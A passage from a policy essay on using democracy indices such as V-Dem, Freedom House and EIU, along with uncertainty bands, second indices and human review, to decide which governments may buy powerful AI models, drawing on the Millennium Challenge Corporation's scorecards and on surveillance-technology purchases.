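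Its questions are unusually relevant to the interior ministry. One is whether people can express political views without fear of surveillance or retribution. Another covers freedom of assembly, with guidance for analysts to consider whether the government bans or restricts public petitions. Independent judges and due process each have their own question. But each question is worth only 4 points out of 100, so a country could in principle get zero on the surveillance question and still score 96.

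Freedom House classifies a country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free by the average of two ratings, not by its total score out of 100. It converts the points for political rights and the points for civil liberties into separate ratings from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). A country is Free if the average is 2.5 or below and Not Free if it is above 5. A country with 30 points for political rights and 35 for civil liberties gets ratings of 2 and 3, so it is Free with a total of 65. A country with 29 and 43 gets two ratings of 3, so it is only Partly Free with a total of 72. A seller with a cutoff of 70 points would therefore refuse the Free country and sell to the Partly Free one.

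Freedom House also labels a country an electoral democracy if it scores at least 7 of the 12 points for the electoral process, 20 of the 40 for political rights overall and 30 of the 60 for civil liberties. Some Partly Free countries qualify, so the rule "Freedom House must consider the country a democracy" is ambiguous, and the seller would have to say which label it means.

EIU's analysts answer 60 questions, most with 0, 0.5 or 1, and turn the answers into five component scores from 0 to 10. They deduct up to a point from a component when a country fails on a few critical matters, such as free and fair national elections. The overall score is the simple average of the five components. EIU uses opinion surveys for some questions, so a country's score can depend on what its citizens think about democracy as well as on what its government does.

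Elections and civil liberties together make up only two-fifths of the EIU score. A country with competent ministries and a ruling party that never loses might get 5 for elections, 8 for the functioning of government, 5 for participation, 7 for political culture and 6 for civil liberties. Its average would be 6.2, which makes it a flawed democracy. On V-Dem's scale, the same country might get 1 for suffrage and elected officials and 0.5 for each of clean elections, association and expression. Its Electoral Democracy Index would be 0.375, well within the autocratic range.

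Analysts at EIU and V-Dem could agree on every fact about this country and still score it differently, because their formulas differ. EIU's formula lets good administration make up for weak competition. V-Dem's electoral formula leaves administration out, and its product term lowers the score when several freedoms are weak at once. If the seller fears repression, EIU's method seems the worse fit.

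### Twelve countries compared

The V-Dem columns below are from Nord and colleagues and cover 2025. The Freedom House and EIU columns show each country's category for 2024. Freedom House still rated the United States Free for 2025, with 81 points, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026).

| Country | V-Dem category | Liberal Democracy Index | Liberal component | Freedom House | EIU |
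| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | 0.74 | 0.91 | Free | Flawed democracy |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | 0.69 | 0.90 | Free | Full democracy |
| Poland | Electoral democracy | 0.64 | 0.83 | Free | Flawed democracy |
| Israel | Electoral democracy | 0.59 | 0.85 | Free | Flawed democracy |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.57 | 0.75 | Free | Flawed democracy |
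| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 0.36 | 0.77 | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | 0.32 | 0.67 | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| Indonesia | Electoral autocracy | 0.30 | 0.56 | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 | 0.58 | Partly Free | Flawed democracy |
| Ukraine | Electoral autocracy | 0.24 | 0.52 | Partly Free | Hybrid regime |
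| Mexico | Electoral autocracy | 0.22 | 0.36 | Partly Free | Hybrid regime |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 0.26 | Not Free | Authoritarian |

A rule that admitted every country V-Dem calls a democracy would let in five of the twelve, the same five that Freedom House rates Free. A rule that admitted EIU's full and flawed democracies would let in nine, adding Singapore, Hungary, Indonesia and India. If countries rated Partly Free were also accepted under Freedom House's ratings, only the United Arab Emirates would be excluded.

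A stricter seller might sell model weights only to countries in an index's top category. Of these twelve countries, only South Korea is in V-Dem's top category and only the United Kingdom is in EIU's. A British ministry refused under V-Dem, or a South Korean ministry refused under EIU, could correctly complain that another respected index puts its country in the top category.

V-Dem's categories also conflict with its scores. It classifies Canada (0.74) and the United Kingdom (0.69) as only electoral democracies, but Cyprus (0.66) and Italy (0.64) as liberal democracies. The category scheme adds separate tests, such as access to justice, which a country can fail despite a high overall score.

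Lower down the scale, V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index and its four categories can rank countries in opposite orders, which could embarrass a seller. Jordan is a closed autocracy with an index score of 0.27, while Mexico is an electoral autocracy with 0.22. Mexico has a far better electoral score (0.47 against 0.28) but a much worse liberal component score (0.36 against 0.76). With a cutoff of 0.25 on the index, a seller could sell to Jordan's interior ministry but not to Mexico's. A cutoff based on the four categories could never produce that result, although both rules use V-Dem data.

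Mexico also shows how much the result depends on which component a seller chooses. V-Dem puts it close to the line between electoral autocracy and electoral democracy, so a seller looking at elections might treat it as borderline, while one looking at courts and legislatures would put it far below Hungary and India. In June 2025 Mexico held its first elections for judges, which supporters could describe as more democratic and critics as a threat to judicial independence. An index that combines elections and courts has to weigh those effects against each other, but a seller who only wants to know about courts can look at judicial independence alone.

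### Why high correlations are little comfort

Publishers often defend an index by showing that it agrees with other indices. Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index has a correlation of 0.85 with Polity and 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights rating. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points fall exactly on a straight line. Two indices with a correlation of 0.90 can still disagree about some countries, so the choice of index can affect which countries may buy powerful AI.

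Most of that agreement comes from easy cases. Every competent expert puts Norway near the top and Eritrea near the bottom, and these large gaps dominate the calculation. But an index is only needed to decide which countries near the cutoff may buy powerful AI, and the gaps between those countries are small.

V-Dem's own figures allow a rough estimate of the problem's size. Its electoral scores for 2025 have a standard deviation of about 0.26, which is roughly how far a typical country lies from the average. With a correlation of 0.90, predictions of V-Dem's score from Freedom House's rating would typically be off by about 0.11. That is small on a scale that runs from 0.02 for Saudi Arabia to 0.91 for Denmark. But 37 of the 179 countries lie within 0.11 of 0.5, the usual minimum for an electoral democracy, and an error of typical size could put any of them on the wrong side.

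Among those 37 countries alone, the correlation would probably be closer to 0.5 than 0.9. This assumes that the two organisations disagree by similar amounts at every level of democracy. If they disagree more about mixed regimes, as seems likely, the correlation would be lower still.

Mixed regimes are also harder because their scores depend more on whether the formula is an average or a product. Both formulas give 1 to a country that scores 1 on everything and 0 to a country that scores 0 on everything. They differ for countries that are strong in some respects and weak in others, which are mostly in the middle. In the earlier example of the country that starts rigging its elections, the average was 0.70 and the product was 0.19.

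Correlation also ignores differences in level. If one index gave every country exactly half the score that another did, their correlation would be 1, yet a cutoff of 0.5 would admit many countries under the higher-scoring index and none under the other. This matters for V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index. Coppedge and colleagues tried several other formulas for it, and the results had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with the official version. The versions differed mainly in their averages, because formulas that rely more on multiplication push scores toward zero. A researcher studying whether democracy helps growth can mostly ignore this difference, but it can change which countries pass a seller's fixed cutoff.

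Democracy indices can be highly correlated without being interchangeable. Casper and Tufis (2003), in *Correlation Versus Interchangeability*, ran the same statistical analyses with different democracy measures and found that their conclusions could change with the measure. Vaccaro (2021) compared the most widely used indices in *Comparing Measures of Democracy* and reached a similar conclusion. If the choice of index can change the result of a study covering a hundred or more countries, it can also change the decision about whether a particular country may buy powerful AI.

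Agreement between indices can also make it seem that there is more separate evidence than there is. Elff and Ziaja (2018), in *Method Factors in Democracy Indicators*, found signs that indicators share some variation because the same organisation produced them. A seller who checks six Freedom House scores for a country has fewer than six independent opinions, because the same small group of people discussed all the scores in one meeting.

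Countries in the middle of the range also change score the most. EIU (2026) describes its full democracies and authoritarian states as extremely stable, and EIU's press release says the recent movement was among the weaker flawed democracies and the stronger hybrid regimes. These two groups are on either side of the line between EIU's democracies and the rest, so a seller who puts the cutoff there relies on the scores that are least stable and on which the indices agree least.

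### Have the experts become too pessimistic?

V-Dem and EIU described 2025 very differently. Using V-Dem data, Nord and colleagues counted 44 countries becoming more autocratic and only 18 becoming more democratic, while EIU announced that an eight-year decline had ended. But EIU's global average rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 10, according to Democracy Without Borders, and V-Dem's electoral average fell by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each change is 0.2% of its scale, which is negligible.

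Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators made a similar point in a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' report. They stand by the data but think some of the report's conclusions about global decline are overstated. They note that the Liberal Democracy Index showed no statistically significant change in 175 of 179 countries between 2024 and 2025.

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) suspected that experts who keep reading about the decline of democracy might start giving lower scores for the same conduct. So they looked at more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections and how large their winning margins are. These showed little global decline over the previous decade, although the experts' scores had fallen.

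Little and Meng considered two explanations for that result. The experts may have become harsher, or leaders may have learned to weaken democracy in ways that do not show up in simple counts. For example, a president who wants a friendly press can jail editors, which an outsider can count, or have a business ally buy the newspapers, which looks like an ordinary sale.

V-Dem scholars led by Knutsen (2024) replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argued that the objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means, and that choosing and coding them also takes judgement. They also tested V-Dem's data and found little evidence that its experts had grown harsher.

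The 2026 commentary suggests that the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. When the principal investigators broke the electoral index into its parts, they found that the average quality of elections had stayed flat over the past decade in countries that still hold them. The decline began with freedom of expression and association, and military coups later added to it. Little and Meng relied heavily on election results, so they would have missed much of the decline even if V-Dem's experts were right.

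The hard question is therefore whether the experts are right about the press and civil society. V-Dem found that media self-censorship worsened in 39 countries between 2015 and 2025. Nobody can count the articles that journalists decided not to write, so experts have to judge how common self-censorship is. The freedoms that matter most to a seller worried about petitioners are the ones where the evidence depends most on opinion.

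V-Dem's statistical model only partly corrects for differences in how strictly experts rate countries. It can correct for an expert who has always been strict, because it estimates each expert's thresholds. It has more trouble with an expert who becomes stricter over the years, because it treats those thresholds as fixed. V-Dem's staff look for experts whose scores suddenly shift across many questions, but they have removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen of about 5,000 experts.

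*Measuring Electoral Democracy with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around the problem by using machine learning to predict expert-based scores from observable facts about a country. This should remove much of the effect of one expert's mood, because the model has to give two countries with the same facts the same score. It can't remove a bias that most experts share, since it was trained on their scores. It would also have trouble scoring a country where the leader's friends buy the newspapers, unless the data included who owned them.

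For a seller using an index as a gate, it matters whether any pessimism among experts affects all countries equally. If experts marked every country down by 0.05, the ranking would stay the same, and the seller could lower the cutoff by 0.05 to compensate. If they marked down only the countries in the news, such as Hungary and India, no single change to the cutoff would correct the error. The seller would refuse those countries partly because journalists write about them, and might admit a country with worse courts that gets less coverage. The debate has mostly been about the global average, which matters less to a seller.

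V-Dem has also checked whether its experts' backgrounds affect their answers. Coppedge and colleagues tested factors such as age, sex, education and views about democracy, and found that only country of origin consistently made a difference. Experts rated their own country more harshly than outsiders did, perhaps because they know more about it. The statistical model takes the expert's country into account, but it has to treat the difference as strictness, even though some of it could come from better knowledge.

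### Does Freedom House favour American allies?

For decades Freedom House received much of its money from the US government, so critics have long suspected it of favoring US allies. The encyclopedia entry *Freedom in the World* records criticism of Freedom House's funding, ideological leanings and subjective scoring, along with its defense that the ratings are independent and evidence-based.

No perfectly accurate democracy score exists, so researchers compare Freedom House's ratings with those of other indices. In *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices*, Steiner (2016) checked whether countries with close ties to the United States got better ratings from Freedom House than from other indices. They did, and the evidence was clearest for the Cold War. This test would not detect a bias towards American allies if every index shared it equally.

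L'Orient Today reported that Freedom House lowered the United States to 81 points for 2025, level with South Africa and below South Korea and Panama. This suggests that Freedom House is not eager to please Washington. But an organisation can be severe about its own government and still be generous to that government's allies, so the lower score only rules out the crudest form of bias.

Even a small bias of this kind would be a problem for a test of which countries may buy. A friendly autocracy could gain a few points for its friendship, which the seller would count as freedom, and this would start to erase the earlier distinction between allies and democracies. A refused government that suspected this bias would have a better argument than usual. If a country scores near the cutoff, the seller could check whether V-Dem's experts, most of whom know the country first-hand, reach the same judgment.

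### Making the choice

Among the main indices, V-Dem's liberal component is probably the best starting point for a seller worried about repression. It covers courts, legislatures and civil liberties, and leaves out elections and administration. V-Dem also publishes its uncertainty estimates, its code and its experts' individual ratings, so an auditor or a government refused a sale can examine how a country got its score. Freedom House's individual questions on surveillance, judges and due process are a useful second check, because different people answer them using a different method.

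The overall Liberal Democracy Index makes more sense for a seller who wants to keep power with democracies, though the Jordan and Mexico case suggests adding a minimum electoral score.

The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) sets out four indices side by side, adding one from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung to the three discussed here. A seller could do the same rather than average the indices, which would give India a middling score and hide the disagreement between V-Dem and EIU. The seller could then admit a country automatically only when two indices agree that it qualifies, and look more closely at the buyer when they disagree. The closer look would cost money, but it is better than letting admission depend on the choice of formula.

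Requiring the indices to agree would make the test stricter. If a country had to be a democracy in V-Dem and a full or flawed democracy in EIU, only five of the twelve countries in the table would pass automatically, and India, Hungary, Indonesia and Singapore would need individual review. A company that sells a lot in India may then favor EIU's index for commercial reasons, so it should choose the index, component and edition before anyone looks up the customers, and record why. V-Dem recalculates past years with each release, so the record should also include the version number.

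## Setting a cutoff when scores are uncertain

A seller that uses a democracy index has to turn each country's score into a decision to sell or refuse. A country that scores 0.49 differs very little from one that scores 0.51, but with a cutoff of 0.50, only the second country's interior ministry can buy the model. The scores also contain errors, so any cutoff will probably misclassify some countries.

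### From a score to a category

The Regimes of the World scheme already sorts countries by published rules, so a seller could copy its cutoffs. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) sets out the tests, most of which use V-Dem's answers to single questions, scored from 0 to 4.

| Category | What a country needs |
| --- | --- |
| Liberal democracy | Everything an electoral democracy needs, plus more than 0.8 on the liberal component, more than 3 out of 4 for access to justice (for men and for women separately), and more than 3 out of 4 for transparent law enforcement |
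| Electoral democracy | More than 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index, more than 2 out of 4 for genuinely multiparty elections, and more than 2 out of 4 for free and fair elections |
| Electoral autocracy | More than 1 out of 4 for multiparty elections, both for the executive and for the legislature |
| Closed autocracy | No minimum |

A country has to pass every test for a category, so one low score can keep it out however high its other scores are. The United Kingdom's liberal component (0.90) and electoral score (0.77) were well above the cutoffs in 2025, so it can only have missed the top category because of access to justice or transparent law enforcement. Israel, with a liberal component of 0.85, must have missed it for a similar reason. V-Dem (2024) attributed Israel's first loss of the label, in 2023, mainly to less transparent and predictable laws and to government attacks on the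 judiciary. The United States also failed the test for the liberal component, with a score of 0.75.

A company that sold only to liberal democracies would therefore refuse a British ministry because of the experts' answers to one or two questions. Those answers may be right, and access to justice matters a great deal to someone who signed a petition. But a single question is usually less reliable than an index built from dozens, because errors have less chance to cancel out.

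Four of V-Dem's principal investigators dislike using these categories to track change. In their commentary on the 2026 report by Nord and colleagues, they point out that the categories divide continuous indices, and conclude that "the breakpoints are arbitrary". The categories can group quite different countries together and separate quite similar ones.

Lührmann and colleagues agree that any cutoff between democracies and autocracies is arbitrary. They cite the political scientist Matthijs Bogaards, who counted at least 14 ways of dividing Freedom House's ratings into the two groups, and at least 18 ways of dividing Polity's. They defend a cutoff of 0.5 on the grounds that a country above it is more democratic than not. But which countries score above 0.5 depends partly on the formula V-Dem chose.

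The tests for elections are easier to defend because the scores have written descriptions. A score above 2 for free and fair elections means that any irregularities did not affect the outcome. Experts can disagree about whether they did, but the cutoff marks a difference voters would care about.

A seller could also use yes-or-no conditions instead of cutoffs. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010) count a country as a democracy only if it has more than one legal party, an elected legislature and executive, and a change of power under the electoral rules that brought the incumbent in. Anybody can check most of this without asking an expert. But as Lührmann and colleagues note, governments in real democracies often have an advantage and keep winning, and autocrats sometimes lose elections they tried to rig. A seller using this rule would have refused Botswana from its independence in 1966 until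 2024, when its governing party first lost an election.

### Countries too close to call

V-Dem's statistical model gives each score a credibility interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. V-Dem puts a country in the "grey zone" when its interval crosses the line between two categories. In the tables, a minus sign means the country might belong in the category below, and a plus sign means it might belong in the one above.

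Nord and colleagues' best estimate for 2025 is 87 democracies. Of these, 13 are just above the line and might really be autocracies, while 8 other countries are just below it and might really be democracies. The number of democracies could therefore be from 74 to 95. The line between electoral and liberal democracy is even less certain. The best estimate is 31 liberal democracies, but 9 of them might really be electoral democracies and 10 electoral democracies might really be liberal ones, so the true number could be from 22 to 41.

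These ranges are worst cases, because the lowest figure is only right if every country just above the line belongs below it. If each of the 21 countries near the democracy line had a 30% chance of being in the wrong category, and the errors were independent, the true number of democracies would probably be between 81 and 90. But the errors may not be independent, since V-Dem's experts could be too harsh or too generous everywhere. In any case, a seller needs to know whether a particular country, such as Kenya, is a democracy, and an accurate world total doesn't help with that.

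The plus and minus signs have slightly different meanings for autocracies and democracies. According to *Regimes of the world with ambiguous cases*, a page from the University of Gothenburg's Quality of Government Institute, a democracy gets a minus if the interval for any one of its three tests extends into the autocratic range. An autocracy gets a plus only if all three intervals reach the democratic level. This makes sense because a country must pass all three tests to count as a democracy. But it may partly explain why V-Dem marks more democracies than autocracies as doubtful. A refused government could complain that the seller checks more carefully for reasons to exclude a country than for reasons to admit it.

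Countries marked with a plus or minus in the previous year's table were much more likely than the others to cross a democracy line by the next edition. For 2024, *Democracy Report 2025* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2025) marked 42 countries this way at one of the two lines. In the next edition, 14 of them were on the other side of that line. Mexico and Zambia dropped out of the democracies, for example, while South Korea and Austria joined the liberal democracies. Of the other 137 countries, only the United States crossed either line.

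Some of the 14 may have moved because V-Dem recalculated its data, and others because their governments changed. Either way, the signs marked nearly all the countries whose treatment under a gate was about to change. They missed the United States because a credibility interval covers errors in measuring the past year, not what a government will do in the next.

### Who passes at each line

The table starts with the strictest rule and relaxes it step by step, using Nord and colleagues' data for 2025.

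| Countries the gate admits | Number | Some of those added at this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal democracies without a minus | 22 | Australia, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
| All liberal democracies | 31 | Austria, Chile, France, Italy |
| The above, and electoral democracies with a plus | 41 | Brazil, Canada, Israel, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| All democracies except those with a minus | 74 | Argentina, Greece, Poland, Portugal, South Africa |
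| All democracies | 87 | Kenya, Malaysia, Moldova, Nigeria |
| All democracies, and electoral autocracies with a plus | 95 | Albania, Indonesia, Mexico, Zambia |

On these data, a rule of selling only to liberal democracies would exclude the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel, though it sounds cautious and acceptable to most Western governments. The countries that qualify have only 7% of the world's population. An American company could hardly apply the rule to its own government. If it exempted the United States, it would have to explain to Canada why one electoral democracy gets an exemption and another doesn't. If it instead sold to every country that might be a liberal democracy, all four would qualify, along with Brazil, Gambia, Vanuatu and three others.

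A rule of selling to any democracy is more workable, though it still excludes the governments of about three-quarters of the world's people. It can also make large decisions depend on very uncertain scores. CSIS expected Malaysia to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026, after the United States and China. V-Dem classed Malaysia as a democracy for the first time in 2023, and has given it a minus in every edition since. If Malaysia's score fell slightly, a seller following this rule might have to stop supplying chips to one of the world's biggest markets.

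The 18 countries that the Biden administration favoured for chip exports in January 2025 look rather like a list of liberal democracies, though how closely they match one depends on the edition of the democracy index.

| Year the data describe | Liberal democracies | Of the 18 favoured countries | Others left out, not counting the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 32 | 18 | 13 |
| 2024 | 29 | 15 | 13 |
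| 2025 | 31 | 16 | 15 |

V-Dem published its 2024 data in March 2025, two months after the announcement, so an official who looked up the scores in January would have found the 2023 data. In those data, all 18 countries were liberal democracies, but six had a minus: Canada, France, Italy, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

The match doesn't show that officials used a democracy index, because countries with good courts also tend to have the competent customs services that officials were looking for. They also left out 13 other liberal democracies, including Switzerland, Iceland, Estonia and Uruguay.

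If the administration had made liberal democracy a formal condition, it would have had to decide within weeks whether to drop Canada, South Korea and the United Kingdom from the favoured group, because they no longer counted as liberal democracies in the new data. Of the three, only South Korea would have qualified again a year later.

### The chance of being on the wrong side

A seller can estimate the risk for a particular country if it knows the score and the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in that score. Suppose the true value equals the published score plus an error, and that the error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. The country is really below the cutoff if the error is more negative than the gap between the cutoff and the score:

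- Chance of being below = probability that error < cutoff − score
- Dividing both sides by the standard error gives Φ((cutoff − score)/standard error)
- This equals 1 − Φ((score − cutoff)/standard error)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. If a hypothetical country scores 0.52 with a standard error of 0.04, and the cutoff is 0.50, its score is half a standard error above the cutoff. Φ(0.5) is 0.69, so there is a 69% chance that the country's true score is above the cutoff.

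| Score, with a cutoff of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.04 | Chance that the country is really below the cutoff |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.52 | 31% |
| 0.54 | 16% |
| 0.55 | 11% |
| 0.58 | 2% |

The bell curve is only an approximation. V-Dem's intervals can be lopsided, especially near 0 and 1, where the scale ends. A seller with the simulated values from V-Dem's model could skip the formula and count how many fall below the cutoff.

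The risk of misclassification is higher when a country has to pass several tests. V-Dem would class a country as an electoral democracy if its best estimates were half a standard error above the line on all three tests. The country would have a 69% chance of truly passing each test, but if the errors were independent, its chance of passing all three would be only 33% (0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69). The errors are probably correlated, because some of the same experts answer related questions, so the true figure would be between 33% and 69%.

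The seller also has to decide how much risk to accept, which should depend on the product. Suppose selling model weights to a country below the line would do nine times as much harm as refusing a country above it. If p is the chance that the country is really below the line, the expected harm is 9p from selling and 1 − p from refusing. Selling does less expected harm only when p is under 10%, which in this example requires a score of about 0.55. With hosted access, where the seller can close the account, the two errors might be equally bad. The seller could then accept any p under 50%, and the cutoff would stay at 0.50.

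The figure of nine is invented, and no seller could calculate the real one exactly, but choosing a rough number is better than using the same cutoff for weights and hosted access by default. p is only the chance that the country's score is on the wrong side of the cutoff. The chance that its interior ministry will misuse the model could be much higher or lower.

### The Millennium Challenge Corporation

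The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency, has used published scores for more than two decades to decide which governments qualify for its money. Congress created it to reward poorer countries that were already well governed, and it offers them large grants called compacts. The scores come from outside organisations and cover three areas named in law: just government, economic freedom and investment in people. MCC publishes its rules in advance each year, most recently in the *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026*.

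Under the Millennium Challenge Corporation's 2026 rules, a country generally has to pass at least 11 of 22 indicators, according to PolicyRisk's *MCC Tweaks Country Aid Scorecards* (2025). It also has to clear two "hard hurdles", however well it does on the other indicators. One requires at least 25 out of 60 points for personal freedom, and the other concerns control of corruption. The personal freedom score appears to be Freedom House's civil liberties total, which is also out of 60. If so, the agency's minimum is 5 points lower than the one Freedom House sets for its own "electoral democracy" label.

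A hard hurdle is much more vulnerable to error than a count of many indicators. Suppose a country truly meets the standard on all 22 indicators, but so narrowly that it has only a 69% chance of passing each one. If the errors were independent, it would have about a 98% chance of passing at least 11, because good luck on some indicators would offset bad luck on others. But it would have a 31% chance of failing a hard hurdle, which would disqualify it whatever its other scores. Hurdles are still useful because without them, a government that jailed its critics could qualify through vaccinations and low tariffs.

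#### Errors in the corruption score

For corruption, MCC has used the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI). Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay, who created them, treat each source as a noisy measurement of the same underlying quality and give more weight to the more reliable sources. The traditional WGI scale has an average of 0, and most countries score between −2.5 and 2.5. The standard error of a country's score is:

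Standard error = 1/√(1 + sum of 1/σ² for every source)

Here σ is the typical error of one source. If σ is 0.6 for every source, a country's score has a standard error of 0.29 with four sources and 0.20 with nine. Poor and very small countries often have fewer sources, partly because companies that sell risk ratings have few customers interested in those countries. The scores can therefore be least precise for some of the countries that most need aid.

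The formula also assumes that the sources' errors are independent. If several analysts have read the same newspaper story about a bribery scandal, their agreement makes the calculated standard error too small.

MCC has traditionally set the pass mark for corruption at the median for countries of similar income. A country 0.1 above the median with a standard error of 0.2 has a 31% chance of a true score below it, the same as the invented country with a score of 0.52. The median also moves, so a country can fail because others in its income group improved. That may be fair when an agency is choosing the best candidates for a limited aid budget. It would make little sense for AI, because a government doesn't become a more dangerous buyer when other countries improve.

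Kaufmann and Kraay raised the problem of error in *Governance Indicators, Aid Allocation, and the Millennium Challenge Account* (2002), before the agency existed. They argued that donors could use the data to separate the best-governed candidates from the worst with some confidence, but could not reliably sort those near the median, where they wanted donors to look at other evidence too.

MCC's board can do that because the scorecard guides its decision but doesn't determine it. In 2004, the agency's first year of selections, the board chose Georgia even though its corruption score was below the median. A new government had taken power a few months earlier and promised to fight corruption, and the data could not yet reflect its actions. Georgia's corruption scores later improved greatly, so the decision looks good in hindsight. But the same discretion would let a board make an exception for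 a useful ally, and a company's sales director would be tempted to make one for a large customer.

#### Did governments try to raise their scores?

Some evidence suggests that they did. Johnson and Zajonc (2006), in *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?*, found that potential recipients improved on about 25% more indicators after MCC's creation than before it, allowing for general trends. Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2012), in *Does Conditionality Work?*, looked at corruption and found a strong effect immediately after the United States announced the programme. The effect weakened as governments became less sure when the money would come and how much they would get.

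The speed of that response is a little suspicious, because reducing corruption usually takes years. A government can announce an anti-corruption commission in a week, and the announcement may impress the people who provide the scores. The studies show that scores improved, but they offer less convincing evidence of how much daily life improved for people who had to bribe clerks.

A cutoff for AI sales would create similar incentives, and some of the results could be very good. If a government gave its courts real independence to buy a model, people who bring cases would benefit whether or not the sale went ahead. But a government could also make changes that exist mainly on paper, such as a new complaints office that never rules against the police, or put pressure on the people who do the scoring. Some of V-Dem's experts live under governments that punish critics. They might face more danger,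 or give more cautious answers, if their ratings affected whether the security services could buy a powerful model.

A single cutoff concentrates these incentives on countries near it. A government at 0.49 would gain a lot from a tiny improvement, while one at 0.20 might not bother. MCC's experience suggests that governments respond less when the reward is vague. A seller that wants to encourage reform should say which products a government could buy at each score and keep the rule stable for several years.

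#### The agency today

MCC has not been very stable. Press reports in April 2025 said the Trump administration was beginning to wind down most of its work, but the agency survived, and that December its board selected Ecuador for a potential new compact. Congress has also widened the pool of candidates to include countries with incomes of up to $7,855 per person, according to WorkTraining's *MCC Unveils FY 2026 Country Selection Criteria and Methodology*. MCC's *Candidate Country Report for Fiscal Year 2027*, dated August 31, 2026, started the next yearly round.

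MCC's experience suggests that a government agency can use published, score-based eligibility rules for a long time and still leave room for judgement. But MCC gives money away, so it can easily turn down many countries each year. An AI seller would lose revenue with each refusal, so it would be under much more pressure to make exceptions.

### Bands, a second index and human review

The simplest improvement is to use a band around the cutoff instead of a single line. With a cutoff of 0.50, a standard error of 0.04 and a 10% limit on the risk of error, the seller would approve countries above about 0.55, refuse those below about 0.45, and look more closely at the rest. QoG's page describes an existing version of this idea, which expands four regime categories into ten by adding separate steps for countries that might belong in the category above or below.

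The edges of a band are as arbitrary as a single cutoff, but crossing one has smaller consequences. A country that slips from 0.56 to 0.54 would lose automatic approval and get a review, while a similar drop below a single cutoff could end all sales. The workload also seems manageable, since on the 2025 data a seller would have to review 21 countries at the democracy line or 19 at the liberal democracy line.

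The width of the grey zone depends on which interval the seller uses. A 68% interval extends about one standard error in each direction, so a country leaves the grey zone once its chance of being on the wrong side of the cutoff falls below 16%. With a 95% interval, that chance has to fall below 2.5%, so many more countries need a review. A seller who uses V-Dem's plus and minus signs also accepts V-Dem's choice of interval, which may be too lenient for deciding who can buy model weights.

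Requiring two indices to agree reduces wrong admissions but increases wrong refusals. Suppose a country's true score is just below the cutoff, and each index has a 31% chance of placing it above. If the indices' errors are independent, the chance that both do so is only about 10%. But a country just above the cutoff, with a 69% chance of passing each index, would pass both only 48% of the time. It is therefore much fairer to review a country when the indices disagree than to refuse it.

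The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so a second index is more useful for catching differences in definition, such as the one between V-Dem and EIU on Singapore. Credibility intervals don't reveal these differences. Lührmann and colleagues found that their categories disagreed with other datasets in 7% to 12% of country-years. If that also held for current data, a second index would conflict with V-Dem on roughly 13 to 21 of its 179 countries, although some of them would already be in the grey zone.

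Bands and second indices identify the difficult cases, but somebody still has to decide them. A reviewer can use information that is too recent or too specific for an index, as MCC's board did with Georgia. But reviews could bring back the lobbying that a published score was supposed to prevent. Limiting reviews to countries inside the band helps, because a sales director then can't ask for an exception for a country that is clearly below it. The company could also set a deadline, require written reasons, and keep people who earn commission on the sale out of the decision.

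The reviewer should ask about the harm the gate is meant to prevent, for example whether the interior ministry obeyed the last court order against it. That would be more useful than trying to decide whether the country's true score is 0.49 or 0.51, which one employee is unlikely to settle if several experts and a statistical model couldn't.

A strict seller of model weights might approve only the 22 countries that V-Dem classes as liberal democracies without a minus, and review the 19 countries close to the line between liberal and electoral democracy. France, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States would all need a review. Their officials might find that insulting, but most would probably prefer a review to a refusal.

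## Testing the gate against known misuse

Once a seller has an index and a cutoff, it can check whether the rule would have worked in the past, provided it knows which governments bought a powerful technology and what each did with it. Nobody seems to have published such a record for advanced AI models, so the nearest evidence comes from facial recognition, police data systems and spyware (software that secretly takes over a phone). Governments have been buying these for more than a decade, and an interior ministry could use any of them against people who signed a petition.

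### Who buys surveillance technology

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) introduced the AI Global Surveillance Index, which covers 176 countries. One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents and other public sources for governments using facial recognition, AI-assisted policing or "safe city" systems, which link a city's cameras to a police command centre. They found at least 75 such governments. The technology was in use in 51% of liberal democracies, 41% of electoral democracies, 41% of electoral autocracies and 37% of closed autocracies.

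A seller can't use these figures to predict who will misuse a system, because they only record who has one. A camera network used to find stolen cars counts the same as one used to find protesters. Feldstein deliberately left out this distinction because governments hide too much of what they do. Money also affects who has these systems. Of the 50 countries with the highest military spending, 40 used AI surveillance, and *Politics doesn't determine whether a government uses advanced AI surveillance*, a news article about the index, suggests that wealth partly explains why democracies use so much of it.

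Feldstein believed that autocracies were more prone to abuse AI surveillance, and that the quality of a country's governance mattered most: its human rights record, rule of law and independent institutions. But his index has no data on abuse, so it can't be used to test the claim.

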